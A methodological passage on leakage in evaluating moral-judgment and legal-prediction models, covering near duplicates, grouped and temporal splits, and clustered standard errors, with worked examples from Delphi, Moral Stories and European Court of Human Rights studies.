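The score is about four points below the headline figure, but leakage may not be the reason. The margin of error for 259 independent cases is about four points, and it is wider here because the situations come in related groups. The researchers also chose contexts that change the verdict, which makes the cases harder regardless of the training data. Delphi scored only 61.3% on MoralExceptQA, a set of vignettes about breaking rules, but that comparison is also hard to interpret because the vignettes are both further from Delphi's training data and deliberately difficult.

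For the journal version, Jiang and colleagues built another test set from questions the public had put to Delphi's online demo, choosing queries that were strongly morally charged and difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each query, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers reported results separately for unanimous and non-unanimous cases. They used the set to test a version of Delphi that combines its predictions with explicit moral rules such as "do not kill". Adding the rules improved accuracy by 3.7 points on these queries but lowered it by 2.0 points on a sample from the Norm Bank.

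The queries came from real users but were selected for difficulty, so the difference between Delphi's scores on the two sets does not measure how much its accuracy drops on new cases. Suppose a system is right on 85% of users' questions, and a researcher looking for difficult ones discards half of those it gets right. Its accuracy on the remainder is 42.5 / 57.5, or about 74%. This is eleven points lower, although its training data and its performance on users' questions are unchanged. An unselected sample from the demo, which had received more than four million queries by the time of the revised 2021 paper, would have been a much better measure of everyday performance.

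Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested whether Delphi answers related questions consistently, which accuracy on a test set can miss. They adapted psychological questionnaires about morality and put each statement to Delphi in several wordings. Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society and the claim that such an action may be wrong. Its support for the claim that acting in accordance with the scriptures can never be wrong scored 10 out of 10 over ten prompts, but only 3.5 when the statement mentioned a religious tradition instead.

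These statements show that two inputs that look like near duplicates to a person may not be near duplicates for the model. A similar example in training doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the accuracy on near cases in the formula should be measured. The statements are more abstract than most of the Norm Bank, so they don't show how often Delphi contradicts itself about ordinary situations.

Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi 16 descriptions of behaviour that people had found odd but not immoral, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It called 11 of them wrong. The labels may partly explain this, because the Norm Bank deliberately includes etiquette along with morality. A held-out set from the same source would be labelled the same way, so it could not show whether a model distinguishes odd behaviour from immoral behaviour.

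### Does success depend on similar training cases?

None of these tests shows what a model does with a similar case once it has learned it. Liu and colleagues, whose ranking experiment came up earlier, tried to trace this inside two fine-tuned models. To rank a random sample of training situations $x_i$ with verdicts $y_i$ against a test situation $x'$, they score each one by

$$S_i = \cos\big(h(x_i),\, h(x')\big)\; P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

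Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of a situation, and the cosine, averaged over the later layers, measures how similar two representations are. The second term is the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict on the training situation.

In nearly every test situation, the models gave more probability to the verdicts from the higher-scoring half of the sample. When they wrote rules of thumb instead of verdicts, they favored the higher-scoring half in 91.2% to 92.6% of situations. The figure would be about 50% if similarity made no difference.

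This only weakly supports the conclusion that a model needs closely similar training cases. The calculation doesn't use the correct verdict on the test situation, so a model that copied the verdicts of similar training cases and was wrong every time would score just as high. The comparison also records only which half wins, so a tiny difference in probability counts as much as a large one.

Another of their results suggests that the model isn't simply copying from training items. For each test item, they looked at the ten training items with the highest scores. In sentiment analysis, where there are only two labels and the model does very well, only half of the ten had the same label as the test item, which is about what random selection would give if the labels are balanced. Evidently, a model can predict a label correctly even when the items this method identifies as supporting the prediction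 are evenly split between the two labels.

Training Mistral to name the moral foundation at stake before giving a verdict raised the overlap between its judgments and the human ones on Social Chemistry from 0.23 to 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten highest-scoring training situations also became less similar to the test situation. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra information reduces the models' need for closely similar training situations, though they think the models still rely on associations between words. They studied only situations with a single moral foundation, which excludes cases like the neighbour's, where different concerns conflict.

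A developer would have to remove near duplicates to find out how much a system depends on them. The panel's organisers could choose 20 families, train the system once with some versions from those families and once with none, and test it both times on the same remaining versions. The difference in accuracy would estimate $a_{\text{near}} - a_{\text{far}}$ for that system. Keeping each family entirely on one side of a split applies the same idea to the whole collection.

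### When a near duplicate is not a leak

Not every near duplicate is leakage, because leakage makes a test easier than deployment, and deployment contains repetition too. Housing offices, for example, hear from worried neighbours, separated parents and debt collectors every week, and many of these requests differ only in the names. By the formula above, a test is too easy only if it contains a larger share of near cases than deployment does.

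If 90% of the requests to one office are near cases, the panel's system will be right on 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5% of them. The random split's estimate of 95% is 2.5 points too high, while the 70% from a test with every near duplicate removed would be 22.5 points too low. In general, an all-near test overestimates accuracy by $(1-q_{\text{dep}})(a_{\text{near}} - a_{\text{far}})$ and an all-far test underestimates it by $q_{\text{dep}}(a_{\text{near}} - a_{\text{far}})$. The random split therefore gives the better estimate whenever more than half of the requests in deployment have a near duplicate in training.

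The relevant measure here is how similar the requests are to the training cases, not to each other. Thousands of users might copy the same question from a social media post that appeared after the panel had finished. Their requests would be near duplicates of one another but far from anything in training. If the system misjudged that question, it would make the same mistake thousands of times.

Some systems are designed to find similar cases. An assistant could keep the panel's rulings in a searchable store, look up those closest to a new request and pass them to a language model as precedents. When the tenant's social worker writes, it would retrieve the ruling on the neighbour and consider whether the duty of care makes a difference. Removing all such rulings before the test would deprive the system of the precedents it was designed to use. A fair test would use the store as it will be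 in use, without the test case itself and any ruling that would not yet exist when the request arrived. If the panel goes on judging cases after the launch, the store will grow, and the share of requests with a similar case in it may rise.

Even then, the developer needs to know whether the assistant applies the precedents or just copies the closest one. In the example with eight verdicts against two, the copying program is right on all the majority versions and wrong on all the minority ones. A system that scores 82% overall might get half of the minority versions right and a few of the majority versions wrong, or it might almost always follow the majority. The developer can tell which by measuring accuracy on the minority versions, but not from the overall score. Having related cases in training helps with this measurement, because the system has seen a tempting precedent and must notice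 the detail that makes it inapplicable.

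## Grouped splits: holding out whole families, norms or topics

If the organisers hold out the whole housing-office family, the system has to judge the neighbour's request without having seen the panel's verdict on any other version of it. A grouped split takes five steps:

1. Choose a grouping key, the property that related cases share. It could be the seed case, the norm at stake or the topic.
2. Look for relatives that the key misses. Software turns the text of each case into a vector, called an embedding, so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The organisers then link pairs above some threshold of similarity, or let a clustering algorithm sort the vectors into groups.
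3. Join all linked cases. If case A has the same seed as B, and B closely resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C look nothing alike.
4. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test by chance, until each set has about the planned number of cases.
5. Repeat with other groups held out, until every group has had its turn in the test.

The panel's organisers could divide their 120 families into five folds of 24, then train and test five times, each time testing on a different fold and training on the other 96 families.

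Researchers sometimes use a much weaker standard. *MoralReason* (2025), which trains language models to decide by a chosen moral framework, defines out-of-distribution performance as performance on scenarios absent from the training set. Even a random split of the panel's cases meets that definition, because the neighbour's request with a different city counts as a new scenario.

### Choosing the key

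Choosing how to group cases is easiest when the organisers know how the cases were produced. *Case Repositories* collected 33 seed cases about legal advice, many from a Reddit forum, and 20 legal experts named the dimensions they considered important. GPT-4 then rewrites a seed along one dimension at a time, and a step size *n* controls how many versions it writes and how finely they differ.

In one seed, the owner of a mobile game company that collects and sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Given the advertisers' data collection as the dimension and *n* = 3, GPT-4 wrote one version in which the advertisers collect nothing, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. The three versions otherwise differ mainly in phrasing.

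Cases made this way need to be grouped by seed. If the organisers grouped them by dimension instead, they could hold out the versions about advertisers and still train on a version of the same company's question that varies the players' age. They also have to keep the seed's identifier attached through later rounds, because crowd workers can edit the generated cases and send them back for judgment. Two seeds from the same forum may describe much the same dispute, so the organisers still have to search for related cases that the identifiers don't link.

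Different keys lead to different estimates, as these examples from the panel show.

| Key | What the organisers hold out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Seed case | All ten versions of the neighbour's request | Accuracy on a new request of a familiar kind |
| Norm | Every case that turns on a promise of confidentiality | Accuracy where the deciding norm is absent from training |
| Topic | Every request for a home address | Accuracy on an unfamiliar subject |
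| Panel member | Every verdict by one member | Accuracy in predicting a new person's verdicts |

The similarity threshold matters for the same reason. A strict threshold links the neighbour's request only to versions with other names. A looser one links it to every request for an address, which turns a split by seed into a split by topic. If the organisers loosen it further, requests for addresses link to requests for phone numbers, and those link to requests for medical records, until one group contains nearly the whole collection and almost nothing is left to hold out.

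*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several keys on the same data. The data come from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers rule on whether the poster was in the wrong. They contain 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 readers on 21,000 posts, about ten per post. The task is to predict a reader's verdict from the post and some of that reader's other comments. The researchers tried fourteen ways of choosing those comments and used three splits from *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022).

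| Held out | Accuracy over the fourteen versions |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 85.7–85.9% |
| Whole readers | 85.3–85.6% |
| Whole posts | 64.8–67.8% |

Holding out readers made almost no difference to accuracy, but holding out posts lowered it by about 19 points. Under the first two splits, the training set contains other readers' verdicts on the same post, so the model can learn how readers tended to judge it. The 86% figure is useful for predicting how one more reader will judge a post that others have already judged, but it is badly misleading for new posts. About 70% of verdicts clear the poster, so a program that always cleared the poster would be more accurate on new posts than any of the fourteen versions. The models had still learned something, since their F1 scores were between 55.8 and 58.6, while always clearing the poster would score about 41.

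A developer might want a test set in which both the posts and the readers are new. But most readers comment on many posts, so grouping all verdicts that share a post or a reader puts the entire dataset in one group. Henderson and colleagues note that removing both overlaps would mean discarding much of the data. If a developer held out a fifth of the posts and a fifth of the readers, and verdicts were spread evenly, 64% of the verdicts would remain for training and 4% for testing. The developer would have to discard the other 32%, which pair an old post with a new reader or the reverse.

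### Held-out norms in Moral Stories

*Moral Stories*, one of the sources of Delphi's training data, has a split by norm. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) collected 12,000 stories, each built around a norm such as "It's good to take a sick puppy to the vet." They embedded the norms, grouped them into 1,000 clusters, and measured each cluster's isolation as the cosine distance from its centre to the nearest other centre. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. They put the stories from the most isolated clusters in the test and validation sets. The average isolation was 0.05 in the training set, 0.10 in the validation set and 0.16 in the test set.

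The researchers also made two splits that don't group by norm. For the lexical-bias split, they found 100 words that occur mostly in moral or mostly in immoral actions, and filled the test set with stories whose actions contain none of them. For the minimal-pairs split, they chose test stories in which the moral and the immoral action differ by the fewest edits. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify actions as moral or immoral. Each story supplies one action of each kind, so guessing would score 0.50.

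| What the model saw | Isolated norms | Lexical bias | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Action and norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The held-out norms were the easiest of the three tests. The gap of four or five points on actions alone is too large to be chance. Each test set has about 2,000 actions, so the standard error of each score is about one point, or somewhat more because the actions come in pairs.

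The most likely explanation is that a new norm removes few of the cues the model relies on. Words that are typical of immoral actions remain typical of them when the norm changes, and only the lexical-bias split removes those words. The norms were also not very new. A cosine distance of 0.16 still means a similarity of 0.84 to the nearest cluster, and a model that has learned from other stories that people approve of caring for animals will probably judge the sick puppy story correctly. The validation scores support this explanation. Given only the actions, the model scored 0.84 on all three validation sets. On the test sets, its accuracy fell to 0.79 for lexical bias and 0.80 for minimal pairs but stayed at 0.84 for isolated norms, even though the test norms were further from their neighbours than the validation norms were.

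Emelin and colleagues report no random split, so we can't tell how much training on related norms would have inflated the score. The same model might have scored 0.85 on a random split, or 0.90. The other two splits can't replace it, because they contain stories selected to be hard in other ways. Even a random split would leave some doubt, since isolated norms may be easier or harder than average regardless of the training data. Training the model with and without other stories about these norms, as suggested earlier for the panel's families, would measure the inflation directly.

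### Newer models and held-out norms

RoBERTa is several generations old. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran newer models on the isolated-norm test set. These were reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people prefer. The test gave each model a story's situation and intention without the norm, and the model had to score the moral path above the immoral one. The five models they examined most closely did so in 88.0% to 95.1% of stories.

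These figures don't show progress on unseen norms. Each path includes both an action and its consequence, and in this dataset moral actions tend to turn out well and immoral ones badly. RoBERTa reached 98–99% when given only the consequence as extra information. Choosing the better of two paths is also easier than judging one action alone. Above all, the researchers didn't train the reward models on the other side of the split, so the split held nothing out. For these models, the test set is just a selection of stories about unusual norms. The dataset has also been public for years, so some of the models may already have been trained on these stories.

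The last difficulty is that even if a developer keeps a norm out of the training cases, any language model has already read a great deal of text in which people follow it, break it and argue about it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by inventing the norms. A model controls a newcomer in a small simulated café or shop whose other occupants follow a hidden rule, such as queueing in a zigzag or staying out of a marked zone. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a visible red cross. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and is then tested on whether it can finish its errands without breaking it.

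The 50 rules are of four kinds, which govern access, procedure, coordination and the allocation of resources such as seats. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, each of a kind also seen in training. Its success rate on those 17 was 0.0% before training and 13.7% after the best of four training methods. At three test episodes per rule, 13.7% is seven successes in 51 episodes, which could come from as few as three rules. The split is also lenient because the held-out rules are variants of rules in training. Holding out a whole kind, such as all the coordination rules, would be a harder test.

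Much larger models did better without any such training. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

These rules are about where to walk and stand, so the scores are weak evidence about moral judgment. They do suggest that a held-out norm is a much harder test when the model can't have learned it elsewhere. The panel's verdicts probably reflect some norms the model could have learned elsewhere and some it couldn't. Most people would agree that a threat to someone's life is a reason to warn her, and a language model will have learned this before it is trained on any of the cases. But the panel may have its own view of how much a refusal of consent counts against that threat, which the model could learn only from the panel's verdicts.

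### When the groups are wrong

Clusters tend to follow wording and topic. Suppose another of the panel's seeds is about a hospital porter who has overheard a patient planning to hurt a pupil's family. He asks the school for the family's new address, which the family has told the school to keep private. This is morally very close to the neighbour's request, but the texts share few words. If the clustering algorithm separates them, one may end up in training and the other in the test, and the split will look clean although it leaks. The opposite mistake, such as grouping a debt collector's request for an address with the neighbour's, is less serious because it loses some training data but doesn't cause leakage.

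Henderson and colleagues sorted readers' comments into ten clusters by their embeddings. Some clusters were topics, such as money or food, but one consisted of expressions of sympathy, and almost all its comments cleared the poster. Holding out that cluster would produce a test set in which almost every verdict was the same. The panel's organisers could have the same problem if they embedded each case together with the panel's explanation of its ruling, so they should embed only the description of the case.

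They might also cluster on something more abstract than the full text, as Emelin and colleagues did by clustering the norms instead of the stories. For cases without a written norm, a person or a language model could first summarise each one without names or setting, for instance as "someone reports a threat to a person who has refused to share her address". The porter's request would then probably be in the same cluster as the neighbour's. But whoever writes the summaries decides which details count, and if they leave out the asker's age, the nine-year-old's case would end up in that cluster too.

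After grouping, the organisers can test the split with a program that gives each test case the verdict from the most similar training case. If the program does clearly better than always giving the most common verdict, related cases may still be on both sides of the split. It may also have found a real pattern (requests from debt collectors might nearly always fail, for example), so somebody has to read the test cases it got right alongside their training matches.

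Scores are also harder to generalise when developers choose the held-out groups instead of drawing them at random. If the panel's organisers draw 24 families at random, the score estimates accuracy on a new family from the same source. The most isolated norms in Moral Stories are outliers by design, so new norms from users may not resemble them. Only one set of norms is the most isolated, so researchers also can't repeat the test over folds to see how much the result depends on the norms chosen.

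### How many cases a family is worth

Holding out 24 of the panel's families gives 240 test cases, which are worth fewer than 240 unrelated ones. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to evaluation. For groups of $m$ cases, it is

$$D = 1 + \rho(m - 1),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results on two cases from the same group. Dividing the number of cases by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $D$ is 5.5, so the 240 cases are worth about 44. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 44}$, or about 7 points. Treating the cases as independent would give 3.

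| Correlation within families | Effective sample size | Standard error at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 86 | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 44 | 6.9 points |
| 1 | 24 | 9.4 points |

The 0.5 is an assumption, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports figures from real tests for comparison. One is a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, so its questions come in families of ten like the panel's. Accounting for the families raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

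Developers don't have to know the correlation in advance, because they can calculate the error from the results. They score each case 1 if the system is right on it and 0 if it is wrong. If family $c$ has $m_c$ cases and a total score of $k_c$, and $\hat{A}$ is the accuracy over all $n$ cases, Miller's clustered standard error is, to a very close approximation,

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \big(k_c - m_c\hat{A}\big)^2}.$$

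Each bracket is the difference between a family's total and what that total would be at average accuracy. The brackets are large when the system tends to be right or wrong on whole families at once. When the results within a family are unrelated, the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If all families are the same size, developers can get nearly the same answer by calculating each family's accuracy and treating the 24 accuracies as their data. Miller also advises them to report the number of groups next to the number of cases. To compare two systems, they should apply the formula to the differences between the systems' scores on each case. Both systems will tend to do worse on the same families, so much of that variation cancels.

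With few groups, even the clustered formula usually gives standard errors that are too small. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a usual minimum, and warns that with 11 to 20, a significance test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The panel's 24 test families are well short of 50, as all 33 seeds in *Case Repositories* together would be. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. For the panel, it would draw 24 families with replacement, compute the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the accuracy varies. This keeps each family together, but 24 families are still little data for estimating that variation. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, scattered around an overall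 one. In the paper's simulations, this model did better than the standard formulas.

Cross-validation makes better use of the families the organisers already have. If they test on all five folds, the 1,200 cases give about as much information as 218 independent ones, and the standard error falls to roughly 3 points. That error estimate is slightly too low, because the five trained systems share most of their training data. The result also describes the training method more than any one system.

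Writing more versions of the same seeds would hardly help. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by $\rho$, so 24 families with a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than 48 independent cases. If the panel had given its 240 verdicts on 120 families with two versions each, the effective sample size would have been 160.

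## Temporal splits in the prediction of court decisions

A grouped split keeps related cases together but ignores when they were decided. A lawyer advising a client can read only the judgments published so far, so a program meant to help her needs a test with the same restriction. A temporal split provides this by training the program on cases decided before a cut-off date and testing it on later ones. The developers choose only the date, while new laws, technologies and events determine how the later cases differ.

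In legal judgment prediction, a program reads a description of a case and predicts the verdict, usually from two or three possibilities. Much of the work uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court rules separately on each article of the Convention at issue, such as Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) or Article 8 (private and family life). Its published judgments present the procedure, the facts, the legal arguments and the verdict, in that order.

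### Cross-validation with mixed dates

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) made the first systematic study of this court's texts in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. They collected 584 cases on Articles 3, 6 and 8, half with a violation and half without. They represented each text by how often it used common phrases of one to four words, and by topics, which are clusters of phrases that tend to occur in the same cases. A support vector machine learned a weight for each phrase or topic, positive if it pointed to a violation and negative if it pointed to no violation. In ten-fold cross-validation, the best version averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

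The folds mixed cases from all years, so the model could learn from judgments that came after the one it had to predict. The sample was also small. Article 6 had 80 cases, or eight per fold, and the standard deviation of accuracy across its folds was 11 points.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2019), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court*, tried to reproduce the result but couldn't, because the earlier team hadn't published the case numbers. The same methods consistently scored lower on their own data. They also suspected a leak, because the earlier models could read the legal arguments section, which sometimes mentions the verdict. Models that read only that section were right just 62% of the time, so it can't have helped much by itself, though many of the cases had no such section.

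### Training on the past

Medvedeva and colleagues downloaded the English judgments on the Court's website up to September 2017 and removed the judges' names, the legal arguments, the verdict and any separate opinions. A similar model averaged 75% accuracy over nine articles when the training and test cases were not separated by date. For the three articles with the most cases, they then trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on two later periods. They also trained on judgments up to 2005 and tested on those from 2016–2017, leaving a ten-year gap.

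A drop in accuracy might simply result from having fewer training cases. To control for this, they cross-validated on a random sample from all years that was the same size as the training set ending in 2013.

| Training and test cases | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years mixed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| All years mixed, smaller sample | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
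| To 2013, tested on 2014–2015 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| To 2013, tested on 2016–2017 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| To 2005, tested on 2016–2017 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Compared with the control, accuracy fell by eight points in the first period and ten in the second. The test sets were small, with 204 cases for 2014–2015 and 286 for 2016–2017, so the averages have standard errors of about three points each. The two drops are roughly two and three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the further two-point fall from the first period to the second is well within the noise, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that prediction gets harder as the gap grows.

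The mixed-date score could also be too high because of how they tuned the model. For each article, they compared 21,600 combinations of settings and text sections by cross-validation, then reported cross-validated accuracy on the same cases, so the best combination may have scored well partly by luck. They also tested the chosen models on violation cases not used in tuning. The models correctly classified 81%, 75% and 65% of these violations of Articles 3, 6 and 8, compared with 81%, 76% and 66% in cross-validation. Luck in tuning therefore seems to account for about one point of the excess, and the mixed dates for most of the rest.

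Another of their experiments suggests what a model can exploit when training and test cases are not separated by date. They gave it only the judges' surnames, and it was still right 65% of the time on average. They infer that the judges influence the verdict to a large extent. A more modest explanation is that the surnames reveal the accused state and roughly when the case was heard, because that state's judge always sits on the case and judges change over time. States differ in how often they lose, and one state may face a run of similar complaints within a few years.

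The text-based models had no access to the names, but they could learn similar cues. A mention of the Chechen Republic, for example, was among the strongest signs of a violation of Article 2, the right to life. In a random split, such a cue is as useful in the test as in training, but it may be less useful for cases from later years, when the complaints may come from somewhere else.

### The ten-year gap

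The table's score for Article 8, 0.46, is worse than guessing. Medvedeva and colleagues suggest that the issues under this article have changed more than those under other articles. Article 8 protects correspondence, for instance, and people corresponded very differently forty years ago.

The figure is based on 56 cases, of which the model got about 26 right. The standard error is nearly seven points and the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 59%, so the model may have been no worse than chance. The model trained up to 2013 got about 36 of the same cases right. The significance of this ten-case difference depends on how many cases the two models disagreed about. If they disagreed on 30, chance would typically produce a difference of about √30, or five to six cases, and a difference of ten would be suggestive but not conclusive.

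Ending the training set in 2005 also shrank it from 356 to 112 cases for Article 3, from 746 to 354 for Article 6 and from 350 to 144 for Article 8. The control for sample size doesn't account for a reduction this large, since it cut the three articles' combined total only from 1,942 to 1,452, whereas the ten-year test had 610. Training on a random sample of 610 cases from the years up to 2013 and testing on 2016–2017 would have separated the effect of old cases from the effect of few cases. Article 3 suggests that accuracy doesn't depend on size alone, because its accuracy fell by only one point when it lost more than two thirds of its training cases.

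### Rebalanced verdicts

The Court finds a violation in most of the cases it accepts. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the collection had 1,230 judgments with a violation and 170 without, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right 88% of the time. To keep the model from learning only to give that answer, Medvedeva and colleagues discarded judgments with a violation at random until the two verdicts were equally common. They did the same within each period of the temporal split.

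Balancing makes the rows of the table comparable, since guessing scores 50% in all of them. It also removes any change over time in the share of violations, so a rise from 70% to 90% between two periods would not show in the test sets.

Accuracy on a balanced test set also differs from the accuracy a lawyer would see in practice. With dates mixed across the training and test sets, the Article 6 model correctly classified 76% of violations and 87% of non-violations. If nine cases in ten were violations, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 87 = 77%, well below the 90% the lawyer would get by always predicting a violation. A developer can balance the training set but leave the test set as it is, and report the accuracy on each verdict alongside the score for always predicting the more common one.

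### Walk-forward testing

One cut-off date gives one measurement, and the years after it may be unusual. Walk-forward testing repeats the measurement. The developers train on everything up to the end of one period and test on the next. They then add that period to the training set, retrain, and test on the one after. Let $f_t$ be the system trained on periods 1 to $t$, let $n_{t+1}$ be the number of cases in the following period, and let $\hat{A}_{t+1}(f_t)$ be the system's accuracy on them. The overall accuracy is

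$$\hat{A}_{\text{wf}} = \frac{\sum_t n_{t+1}\,\hat{A}_{t+1}(f_t)}{\sum_t n_{t+1}}.$$

Each case is used first for testing and then for training, so no case helps to predict an earlier one. This simulates a developer who retrains the model at the end of every period. If the developer retrains less often, the test should leave a gap and measure $f_t$ on period $t+h$, where $h$ is the longest time the system will run without an update. The model's settings should also be chosen using only cases from before the test period. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling retuned their model on cases up to 2013 for their temporal split, because settings chosen on all years would have brought information from the test period into the model.

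In 2017, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman predicted whether the US Supreme Court would affirm or reverse the ruling under review, and how each justice would vote, with a model that they retrained after each term. Medvedeva and colleagues give its accuracy as 70.2% for cases and 71.9% for votes. A baseline for comparison should also use only earlier terms, for example by predicting for each term the outcome that had been most common until then.

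The model used a database rather than text. In the database, legal experts describe each case by some 240 variables, many of which could have been known before the decision. But the experts code each case shortly after it is decided, so using the database for prediction assumes that knowing the outcome doesn't affect how they code the other variables.

In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) compare the two kinds of temporal test. They call a single cut-off "fixed evaluation" and walk-forward testing "streaming evaluation", and worry that an event such as Brexit or the Covid-19 pandemic may fall on one side of a fixed cut-off and distort the result. They used six tasks from three collections. Two contain British and EU legislation, which models had to sort by topic. The third contains 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, used for two tasks. Models had to name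 the articles the Court found violated in one, and the articles the applicant had invoked in the other.

Their first experiment separates the effect of the training cases' age from that of their number, which the ten-year test could not do. They sorted the training documents by date, trained one model on the older half and another on the more recent half, and tested both on the same later documents. The model trained on the recent half scored higher on all six tasks and all three measures. For violated articles, the macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the articles, so that rare ones count as much as common ones) was 52.3 with the recent half, 47.7 with the older half and 53.3 with both. The first two scores have standard deviations of six and three points, so this task alone is weak evidence, but the agreement across tasks makes it likely that recent training data are more useful.

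The two evaluations sometimes favour different methods. Santosh and colleagues tested a method that trains the model on the periods in chronological order instead of shuffling all the years together. In assigning EU legislation to 127 topics, this method beat ordinary training by 0.8 points of macro-F1 under fixed evaluation and lost by 1.0 under streaming evaluation. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs or periods, so a developer who picked a method by a single cut-off would have been relying on noise.

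Santosh and colleagues also tried five methods designed to stop a model from forgetting older material as it learns newer material. Under streaming evaluation, these methods beat ordinary training in most comparisons, and more consistently than the fixed evaluation had suggested. The paper says that all five did better on every task and measure, but three of them had a slightly lower macro-F1 than ordinary training on the articles that applicants invoked.

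An average over periods may understate how well the latest system does, because the early tests in a walk-forward series use systems trained on few cases. It can also hide variation from year to year. For violated articles, ordinary training had an average micro-F1 of 69.3, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions instead of averaging over articles. A plot of the scores in chronological order shows whether the system is improving and whether one bad year accounts for a low average.

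### Text written after the outcome

A program can do well on later cases and still be unable to predict the outcome of a pending one, because a cut-off date controls which cases go into training but not when the case descriptions were written. In the studies of the European Court described so far, the models were given the facts as stated in the published judgment, and the Court writes that account after it has heard both sides and formed a view. A lawyer who wants a prediction doesn't have this text, because it is published with the verdict.

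*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) explains why the facts in a judgment differ from what people knew beforehand. Facts emerge during a case, as each side answers the other and witnesses change their accounts. Where the parties disagree, the court decides whom to believe, and it then reports mainly the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. Judgments are therefore often "highly selective summaries of the original case record", a phrase the paper quotes from other researchers. A judge who has decided that the police used excessive force may dwell on the applicant's injuries, and a model can learn to associate such passages with a violation.

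Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 used information that was available before the decision, and seven of those used text. Three more might qualify, but their data were private. Some papers in the wider group reported accuracies of 98% or 99%, while accuracy in the 12 ranged from 56% to 79%. Among the text-based models, one reached 67% from plaintiffs' claims, another reached 61% from complaints, and only one system exceeded 70%. The two groups cover different courts and questions, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of using information that wasn't available before the decision.

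Aletras and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in 2016. They wanted to use the applications and briefs but had no access to them, so they used the judgment's account of the facts as a "crude" proxy. They gave three reasons why the proxy might be good enough: the European Court usually takes the facts from national courts that have already heard the case, it has to word them neutrally, and the parties seldom dispute the facts, only whether they amount to a violation. The researchers added that the assumption needed more evidence.

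*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) tested models on text published before the judgment. For part of its caseload, the Court publishes a "communicated case", a summary of the applicant's complaint with questions to the accused state, often years before it rules. The researchers matched these documents to the eventual decisions, then trained and tested models on the same cases twice, once with the communicated text and once with the facts from the judgment. They trained each model on cases decided from 2000 up to a given year and tested it on those decided the next year. The table gives the macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two verdicts) for a support vector machine (SVM) and for H-BERT, a language model that processes each stated fact separately before combining them.

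| Year of decision | SVM, text from before | SVM, text from judgment | H-BERT, text from before | H-BERT, text from judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

From 2016 to 2019, using text from the judgment raised the score by 11 to 28 points. Both columns come from a temporal split, so splitting by date did not remove this advantage. The more advanced model was clearly better than the simple one on the judgment text but hardly better on the earlier documents. Years of progress on the usual test might therefore do little to improve actual prediction.

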